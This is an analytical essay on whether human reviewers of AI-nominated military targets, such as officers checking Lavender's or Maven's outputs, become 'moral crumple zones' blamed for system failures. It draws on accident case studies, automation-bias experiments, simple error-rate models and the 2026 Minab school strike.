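# Reviewers of algorithmic targets as moral crumple zones

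## What a moral crumple zone is, and who reviews targets

Several armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, use software that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets. They say a person approves every target before a strike. Suppose an officer approves a strike that destroys a building the software had marked as a weapons store, and families turn out to have been living there. When investigators ask why she approved it, she can reply that the software had marked the building, that its marks were usually right, and that she had neither the time nor the data to see that this one was wrong. But the form records the approval under her name and does not mention the engineer who trained the software or the official who bought it.

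She may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. Elish describes the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which went online as a preprint in 2016. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by folding up in a crash and absorbing the force. In an automated system, the human absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish says this can happen by accident or by intention.

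### Elish's cases

Her first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down, as its designers had intended. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not reach the tank because somebody had left a valve closed after a routine test two days before, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level they most needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

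The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. She objects that later accounts left out much of the story. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" this would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

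The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading, the autopilot gave control to the pilots, and the aircraft switched to a mode that lacks the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after the stall warning sounded, when he needed to push it down. The warning made matters worse because it stopped when the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, then started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

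The French investigators named a combination of causes, including the crew's responses and training and the way the aircraft gave feedback. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN began its report with the blocked tubes and went straight on to pilots who did not know how to react. It mentioned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the part, though not yet on this aircraft.

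Elish cites two rules that are more relevant to targeting than the crash is. An American federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flight the software controls. And regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot that hands over a confusing emergency with the required notice has therefore not officially malfunctioned, which leaves the pilot as the only component that could have.

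In Elish's account, press coverage is a large part of why operators get blamed. Reporters want a cause before investigators have found one, and they settle on the last person to touch the controls. Elish thinks these impressions can then influence official reports and the law. This is plausible, but she did not measure it. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the headlines that followed, most of them American, and she says she is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

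Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician entered commands in a certain rapid sequence, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error that implied it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish offers two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The public did not hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not have known that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain.

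### Three conditions

Elish's cases share three features that together make a usable test, though she gives no checklist. The operator had limited control over what went wrong, a rule or job description made the operator responsible anyway, and the operator received blame out of proportion to that control.

A person in a moral crumple zone has limited control, but does have some. The Therac-25 technicians had almost none and nobody blamed them, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 could have prevented those disasters by acting differently. It seems that a person needs some visible part in a failure to be blamed for it. A reviewer is the analyst, targeting officer or other staff member who checks a target that software has proposed. Control, for a reviewer, means being able to tell a wrong proposal from a right one and being able to stop the wrong one. An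 officer who has a working veto but no means of knowing when to use it has only the second ability.

Formal responsibility is easy to find in the military case, since the approval exists to record it. Disproportion is harder to establish because it requires some idea of how much blame would have been fair, and Elish does not supply a measure. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to providing one. It holds a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Devitt (2022), who writes about targeting by teams of soldiers and AI systems, sets similar conditions (knowledge of the situation, the ability to intervene, freedom to decide) but adds that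 ignorance excuses people only if they did not bring it on themselves. An officer who had the footage and the time to watch it, but approved the target without looking, is therefore at fault and not a crumple zone.

A person can also be at fault and still take a disproportionate share of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was in charge. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might file charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over. Porter and colleagues say the driver was negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. A reviewer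 might likewise deserve some of the blame for a bad strike and still take blame that belongs to other people.

### Gaps, sinks and scapegoats

Three other ideas lie close to this one, and writers often run them together.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person fairly bears responsibility. Under the conditions of Porter and colleagues, a wrongful strike leaves such a gap if everyone involved, from the programmer to the commander, lacked either control or foresight. In a moral crumple zone, someone is blamed, but it is the wrong person or the blame is too great. If the officer in the opening example is a crumple zone, investigators who search further up the chain may well find people who deserve blame more than she does, whereas if the case is a true gap, they will find no one.

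In practice, a moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. Elish claims that operators absorb responsibility where nobody has worked out who should carry it, so a gap may go unnoticed because the operator is there to take the blame. The problem of many hands makes this more likely. When many people have each contributed a small part, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible and easy to pick the last one. Porter and colleagues deny that responsibility can simply disappear, and hold that it must trace back to people and institutions somewhere in the system's life. That is more a premise than a finding, and someone who believes in true gaps will not accept it.

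The liability sink is a narrower idea from medicine. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) takes the name from the heat sink, the component that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Suppose a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system and a patient is injured. Under English law the patient could try to sue the software company, but would have to prove a defect inside an opaque product, and software sold without hardware may not legally count as a product. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital that employs her is liable for her negligence and has money to pay. The claim therefore goes to the doctor because she is the easiest to sue, even if neither the press nor the public blames her. The same mechanism applies in war only where there is a claimant and a civil court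 to hear the claim.

Porter and colleagues describe what happens to the operator as scapegoating, which is reasonable in ordinary speech, but Elish means something more specific by a moral crumple zone. A scapegoat can be anyone, and we usually imagine superiors choosing one to protect themselves. A moral crumple zone is a position that exists before the accident, because the rules and the division of tasks already determine who will take the blame, and the technology ends up looking faultless. Replacing the officer with a more careful one would not remove the position.

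### Software that recommends, and people who approve

The software is a decision support system, which gathers data and recommends targets or actions but does not fire. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always return the same answer to the same input. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews these newer systems and sorts them by purpose. Some organise and present sensor data, others make predictions (for example, that a given person belongs to an armed group), and others recommend a course of action.

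How hard the output is to check depends on which of these the software is doing. If it labels a shape in an image as a truck, a reviewer can check the label by looking at the image. Devitt points out that when the software combines phone records, past movements and thermal imagery to infer why a group of people is meeting, the reviewer needs to know the circumstances in which that sort of inference fails. Few people outside the development team are likely to know that.

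Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone activates it. Diplomats and scholars argued about that possibility for years. With decision support, a person decides whether to act on the software's recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee the quality of the person's involvement, and that reviewers may become "rubber stamps". They are wary even of the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement.

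Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. American doctrine for targets that come up during an operation divides it into six steps:

1. Find: sensors or analysts detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts establish where it is and what it is.
3. Track: they keep it under observation.
4. Target: staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval.
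5. Engage: a crew or a battery carries out the strike.
6. Assess: analysts examine what the strike did.

Software can contribute to every step except the decision to approve. Its typical output is a nomination, a person, building or object that it proposes as a target, usually during the first three steps. A reviewer then checks the nomination and records her approval, called the sign-off, which lets it move on to the people who plan and authorise the attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel, the group she belongs to, do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. A commander who sees the target later has some reason to rely on the check that staff have already made.

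The best-known American system is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single display. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) describes yellow boxes that mark potential targets, blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another tool that proposes a weapon for each target. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Only some users review targets, since the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, supply and budget data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

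Israel's army has used two systems to nominate targets in Gaza. Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Lavender reportedly uses surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants to score, from 1 to 100, how likely each is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Accounts differ on what the reviewers of these systems do. A senior technology officer at US Central Command said in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that humans had double-checked its recommendations. The Israeli army says that intelligence researchers receive Gospel's recommendations and that operational and legal advisers examine them further. Most public knowledge from insiders comes from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the outlets' military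 sources described people working through a checklist under pressure to produce targets and, with Lavender, spending about 20 seconds on each name. The army replied that Gospel and Lavender are "merely tools" and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not verify either version. Both versions include several people between the software and the strike, but they differ on whether those people actually examined the recommendations.

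Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that ran as Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This description may well be accurate, but it also has much the same effect as the autopilot's certification. If the software only recommends targets, then a wrong nomination is a poor recommendation, and only somebody who approved the strike can be responsible for the wrongful decision.

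Devitt expects blame to follow the same path in war. She calls the soldiers concerned "cooked apples", meaning good people whose own institution has put them where nobody could decide well. She asserts that society will probably punish them, while those who create, deploy and maintain the systems answer for little. Elish's own material gives a reason to doubt this forecast. Her crumple zones form after public accidents, where everyone can see the pilot or driver. Armed forces mostly investigate themselves, often slowly and in secret, and the public may never learn who the reviewer was. In a strike like the one that hit a school in Minab, Iran, many people have some part in the decision, and most of them are unknown to the public. Blame might fall on the reviewer, a commander, or nobody.

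Whether blame falls on reviewers, and whether they had enough control for that to be fair, are questions about accountability, meaning who has to explain a decision and face the consequences. Armed forces point to the reviewer's approval as what makes a machine-nominated strike acceptable. Whether that approval makes the strike legitimate is a separate question. Legitimacy here means the right to make a decision and have it stand, not the public's belief that such a right exists.

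## How much control a reviewer has over the decision

A reviewer's control over the decision depends largely on what her superiors provide or withhold. She needs relevant knowledge, and enough time to use it, to recognize a wrong nomination. She also needs the authority to refuse it, and her refusal has to take effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives almost the same list for human oversight of AI in general, and describes approval as "largely formal" where these conditions are missing.

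A reviewer needs to know more than the software's score. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that analysts need to understand how a model arrived at both the target and its stated certainty. He adds that they should confirm the result with another kind of intelligence, such as an informant's report. The other evidence has to be independent. If the phone that led the software to mark a man has changed hands, a reviewer who confirms the target from the same phone's records will repeat the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so agreement between two such tools may be weak evidence that a target is correct.

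A reviewer also needs to know how her earlier approvals turned out. Sylvia notes a report that the Israeli army stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. A reviewer working under that policy could approve hundreds of targets without learning that one of them was wrong.

A reviewer may have the authority on paper to override a system but risk harming their career by using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says real oversight requires that overriding the system not harm a person's career, even where managers measure staff by how much they get through. An officer whose commander counts approved targets per shift lacks that protection. The book also requires "tracing", meaning that the system's behaviour must lead back to somebody who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is formally responsible but can do neither fails this condition.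 A refusal also achieves little if a colleague can approve the same nomination an hour later.

### Whether the outcome would have differed

Whether the reviewer is an author of the decision depends on what she would have done if the nomination had been wrong, which shows only over many nominations. A simpler test is whether the outcome would have differed without her, but this is misleading for a single approval. An approval leaves the nomination unchanged, so the strike goes ahead as it would have without a reviewer, even if she spent a whole day on the file.

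Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong nomination, and f the chance that she rejects a right one. A fraction e(1 − c) of all nominations is wrong and gets through, and a fraction (1 − e)(1 − f) is right and gets through. The wrong share of approved targets is therefore:

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations and 10 per cent of them are wrong. The values of c and f below are assumptions that illustrate the formula, not measurements from a real targeting unit.

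| Reviewer | c | f | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 20% | 20% | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Barely checks | 5% | 1% | 95 | 891 | 9.6% |
| Checks carefully | 60% | 5% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

Whenever c equals f, the share of wrong targets on the list stays at 10 per cent, so random rejections don't improve the list. Yet the random reviewer in the table rejects 200 nominations, while the careful one rejects only 105. An armed force therefore can't show that its reviewers have control by counting the nominations they rejected. It would have to investigate a sample of approved and rejected targets and find out how many of each were wrong.

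Rejecting targets at random would still spare 20 of the 100 wrongly marked people if commanders did not replace the rejected targets. If they intend to carry out 1,000 strikes regardless, and replace rejected targets with others further down the list, random rejection leaves the number of wrong strikes at 100. The number would be about 96 with the reviewer who barely checks and about 45 with the careful one.

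The reviewer does not control e. Her review multiplies the odds that a target is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − f), whatever the initial odds. If somebody lowers the score at which the software nominates people, and the share of wrong nominations doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the careful reviewer's approved list will be 9.5 per cent wrong, compared with 10 per cent at the old setting with no reviewer.

### The Lavender testimony

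The most detailed public account of a review like this concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, and the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of what he wrote for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers are anonymous, so readers cannot check what posts they held or what they could have seen.

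According to these officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had marked somebody or look at the raw intelligence. For a supposed junior militant, they checked only that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed groups have no women. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

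A check of this kind hardly ever rejects a real militant, so f is close to zero, and c is the proportion of women among the wrong nominations. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the reviewer would hear a woman's voice and reject the target, but would approve it if the phone had gone to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. For a man whom Lavender had marked in error, the outcome would have been the same with no reviewer.

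The 10 per cent error rate is doubtful. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and one officer complained that this boundary was vague, since it was unclear whether it included someone who helped Hamas without being paid or who had left years before. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. B. said that the army attacked at a lower score on days without enough targets, and that when it broadened the category, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel. If he is right, e was probably well above 10 per cent on some days, and the officers at the screens had not chosen the threshold.

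The testimony also suggests that refusals did little to reduce the number of strikes. An officer called C. said that when an attack fell through, you moved straight on to the next target, because there were "another 36,000 waiting".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*, which had published a parallel report. The IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described what the journalists called a system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

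This denial addresses what the software is and what the rules require, but not the 20 seconds or the sample check. A directive that analysts must examine targets is weak evidence that they did so under pressure. The claim that no such predictive system exists is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the commander of the army's data science and AI centre described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. He also said that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions.

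The officers' version also warrants caution. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Relying on a later news report, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. They make this claim in one footnote and do not argue it at length. If they are right, the reviewers were less rushed than B. said, but someone above them had still decided how many errors to tolerate. The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, while others dated the authorisation to about two weeks in. The figure of 37,000 therefore counts the people Lavender marked, not those reviewed or killed.

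The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both sides may be telling the truth. The army may be describing how it designed the process, and the officers how they used it in the first weeks of a shocking war. Elliott's best evidence is the army's own announcements, which reported strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, and finds it implausible that they reviewed targets diligently at that rate. But ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, 50 times as long as B.'s 20-second check. The army had probably also validated some of those targets before the war. These figures show haste, but they do not confirm that checks took 20 seconds.

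A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the article's comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and he warned against building a case on unnamed sources. He took part in thousands of target reviews late in the American war in Afghanistan, and he says concerns he raised averted several strikes that would have caused civilian casualties. This is only his own account, but the reviewer he describes had expertise, time, and commanders who listened. He also says the scale of the fighting in Gaza is not comparable. Sylvia thinks outsiders cannot settle what happened unless the army opens its systems to them, but he also thinks the number of targets struck makes thorough analysis of each one unlikely.

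### What more time would cost

Reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. A hundred reviewers working twelve-hour shifts could finish the 30-minute reviews in a little over fifteen days. The time a reviewer has for each target therefore depends partly on how many people the army assigns and how fast it chooses to strike. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* (2024), which summarises the *Guardian*'s report, several staff used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. Pressure to speed this up grew after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

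Suppose that a reviewer who barely checks would become the careful one in the table if given 30 minutes for each nomination. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 nominations are errors, 3,700 people are on the list by mistake. The short check removes 185 of them and the long one 2,220, so each additional person removed takes about nine more hours of an analyst's time. The long check also drops about 1,330 more real militants from the list, which an army at war will count as a loss.

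One of Abraham's sources defended the short check by saying, roughly, that verification was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander, and that for a junior militant you accept the software's margin of error. But a wrong nomination could kill far more than one person. Two of the officers said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant it attacked, and it often attacked them at home. A mistaken strike could then kill a whole household with no militant in it, and nine hours does not seem much compared with that.

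More time helps a reviewer only if she has something to examine. If she has only a name, a score and a voice recording, she will know little more after half an hour than after 20 seconds.

### Giving way to the software

A reviewer with good evidence and enough time may notice a mistake and still assume the software is right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It lowers c even when the other conditions are met.

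*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare that tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or allies. The robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

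The first experiment had 135 participants. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Reversal rates were similar for decisions about whether to kill (61.9 and 66.7 per cent). Whether the robot looked and behaved like a person made only a slight difference.

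Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. Participants were on average only a little over 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. Asking for a second opinion is reasonable when you are nearly guessing. The participants were also not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. Still, every participant committed to an answer before hearing the robot's. A reviewer who sees the nomination first has no earlier answer to defend, and may be more suggestible.

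The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much this could matter. The careful reviewer notices 60 per cent of wrong nominations and wrongly doubts 5 per cent of right ones. Suppose she acts on her doubts only 41.7 per cent of the time, as participants in the first experiment did. She then stops only 25 per cent of wrong nominations (c) and about 2 per cent of right ones (f), and the wrong share of what she approves rises from 4.5 to 7.8 per cent. Applying a laboratory rate to a targeting room is a large assumption, but the example shows how a reviewer can notice most wrong nominations and still stop few of them.

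More recent studies have used people closer to the job. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a command simulation, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians (6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers (4 million). After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

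About as many cadets changed their answers after advice from the robot (49 per cent) as after advice from the human (48 per cent). This suggests that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague's advice, which a human analyst would also receive. The study cannot show how much of the change was due to the advice, because no group of cadets answered twice without advice. It also provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch errors, because the dilemma had no correct answer, whereas the software's identification of a target is either right or wrong.

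The experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin is more relevant and more encouraging. In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task, the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its worth. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

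The cadet survey is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will defer as readily as Holbrook's volunteers did, but weaker evidence about a targeting unit at war. The cadets were volunteers who typically spent 12 minutes on the survey for a small course credit, and no commander was demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. B. described the same thing happening in his unit, which at first checked that the machine had not become confused, then stopped checking once it was "getting it right" most of the time.

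Trusting the software less is not always safer. When the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. A reviewer helps only if her disagreements with the software are right more often than chance.

### Signing an empty check

B. said he knew his check added nothing, but he kept approving targets. One could argue that he therefore cannot be a moral crumple zone, because anyone who knowingly performs a useless check is at fault for doing so. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* leans toward this view, emphasizing that officers approved strikes in 20 seconds while knowing that about a tenth of the targets were mistakes.

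The objection is right about foresight. B. could not tell which of his targets were wrong, but he could tell that some were. Suppose a reviewer approves 24 people in a day, each with a one in ten chance of having been marked in error, and her check catches none of the errors. There is a 92 per cent chance that at least one approval is wrong, and after a week it is practically certain. She may be right that she could not have known about any particular death, but that is a poor excuse for the whole series.

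The fact that somebody else would have signed does little to excuse a reviewer, since every member of a firing squad could say that the prisoner would die without his bullet. The authorship test shows that a reviewer's work had no effect on which targets were wrong, but not that she had no choice about taking part.

The reviewer can be at fault for signing even though she doesn't control whether the nomination is correct, because she does control whether she signs. Part of that fault is a kind of dishonesty, since a sign-off implies that somebody examined the target. If her commanders designed the 20-second check, she is not deceiving them, but she is still helping to create a record from which investigators and the public will conclude that a human analyst examined each case.

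How serious a reviewer's fault is depends on why she signed. She may not know that the check is meaningless, because she has heard that the software is reliable and assumes that a more senior analyst has already examined the evidence. In that case she is little to blame, unless she avoided finding out. The officers Abraham interviewed knew about the 10 per cent error rate, but others who worked beside them may not have known.

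Other reviewers know how little the check catches but sign under pressure. B. said superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us", and the officers said they were in effect asked to treat Lavender's output as an order. The worse the consequences of refusing, the more pressure reduces blame. Being shouted at is a weak excuse for approving a strike on a family home, while the threat of prison would be a much better one. A reviewer may also have a respectable reason to stay, because even the male-or-female check caught a few mistakes and her replacement might skip it. But this justifies staying only if she uses what little power she has, for instance by reporting that the check misses nearly everything.

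Some of the officers accepted the arrangement willingly. Despite his complaints, B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that it was easier because the machine "did it coldly". His view is defensible, since a grieving officer may well judge worse than software does. But an officer who would have chosen the arrangement cannot also claim that it was forced on him.

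When the number of attacks dropped, another source added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets were at home, "totally of my own accord". He said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision, and that nobody at a high level had made it. He clearly meets the test of authorship, because without him those people would not have gone into the tracking system that day. Blaming him for that decision would not be misplaced, because he had plenty of power over how many people the army hunted, even if he had no way of knowing which of them Lavender had marked by mistake.

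B. is to blame for signing the approvals, and perhaps for not protesting. But someone else decided, after a sample of a few hundred names, that an error rate of one in ten was acceptable and that nobody needed to look at the evidence any more.

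## How responsibility is spread along the kill chain: the Minab school strike

Lavender's reviewers at least knew which decisions were theirs. B., for example, could say how long he spent on a name and what he checked. A strike on a fixed site, such as a building or a base, usually involves many more people, some of whom did their part years earlier and never heard about the attack.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times ran under the title *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. According to the investigation, a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting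 staff, lawyers, commanders and a launch crew, but nobody in that sequence stopped this strike.

### Many hands and one record

Minab is a case of the problem of many hands. Holding anyone responsible is hard partly because outsiders see the ruined building but not the messages and meetings that led to it, and each person inside saw only one stage. But it could still be hard even if investigators had every message. The analyst who wrote a database entry ten years ago had no particular strike in mind. The targeting officer relied on the entry, the lawyer on the officer's description, and the commander on the lawyer. Each had some reason, perhaps a good enough one, to think nothing was wrong.

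Blaming whoever was in charge would be quick and would give commanders a reason to run a careful staff. But a commander who approves hundreds of targets can't examine them all, so he may be punished for an error he had no way of finding. Blaming the whole organisation treats the analyst who noticed the mistake the same as the colleague who ignored it. The alternative is to ask what each person in the chain could have known and stopped. This would distinguish people who were careful from those who weren't, but it is slow and needs records that armed forces rarely publish.

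An armed force might reply that more hands also mean more checks. Suppose a wrong target passes k reviewers, and each has a chance c of catching the error. If their chances are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes the next one's no more likely, the error survives all of them with probability:

(1 − c)^k

Five checks work well together even if each one is mediocre. If each reviewer catches half the errors, about 3 per cent of wrong targets get through.

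Reviewers who all read the same file are not independent. Suppose there is a chance q that the file hides the error completely, for instance because it lists a building under a use the building no longer has. Then nobody will find the error in the file, however long they look. Otherwise, with probability 1 − q, the file gives the error away and the reviewers catch it at their usual rate. The error now survives with probability:

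q + (1 − q)(1 − c)^k

If q is 80 per cent, about 81 per cent of wrong targets get through the same five reviewers. The numbers here are illustrative, and no armed force has published values for c or q.

| Arrangement (c = 50%) | Wrong targets that survive |
|---|---|
| Five reviewers, each with separate evidence | 3.1% |
| Five reviewers, one shared record (q = 80%) | 80.6% |
| Six reviewers, one shared record (q = 80%) | 80.3% |
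| Five reviewers, one of whom has separate evidence | 40.6% |
| Five reviewers, one better-kept record (q = 40%) | 41.9% |

Adding a sixth reader of the same record hardly helps, and no number of such readers can bring the figure below 80 per cent. The figure would halve if one of the five had a separate source, such as a fresh satellite photograph, or if the record were kept well enough to hide errors half as often. On these assumptions, the clerk who updates the database has far more influence over wrong strikes than any of the officers who sign.

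The formula also shows why each reviewer can truthfully say that she made little difference, although the reviewers as a group could not. Removing one of the five who share a record raises the survival rate by about 0.6 percentage points, while removing all five raises it by more than 19. The five individual differences add up to only about 3 points, so most of the reviewers' combined effect is not counted in anyone's individual share.

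This excuse is also weaker than it sounds. If an error would kill 150 people, lowering its probability by 0.6 percentage points saves 0.9 lives on average, which is a large effect for one person doing an ordinary job properly.

Adding reviewers can let more errors through if each one checks less carefully because the others are there. Five independent reviewers who each catch 20 per cent of errors let 33 per cent through, while two who each catch half let 25 per cent through.

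### The school in the target database

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation described it to Bloomberg, and more than two dozen other people explained targeting procedures or gave background. All of them spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against the documents.

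There is better evidence for the death toll, although published figures range from 152 to 175. Iranian state media reported about 150 dead by the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In March, The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* gave a figure of at least 175, also from state media. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including a six-month fetus. The explosions had torn many bodies apart, and an Iranian parliamentary health spokesman said that about 40 per cent could not be identified at first.

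Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. It adds a name from a government list to its minimum count only when an independent source supports it. Its page also still shows an earlier minimum of 152. According to the news agency AP, researchers had no access to the site, Iran had shut down the internet, and families feared retribution for speaking out.

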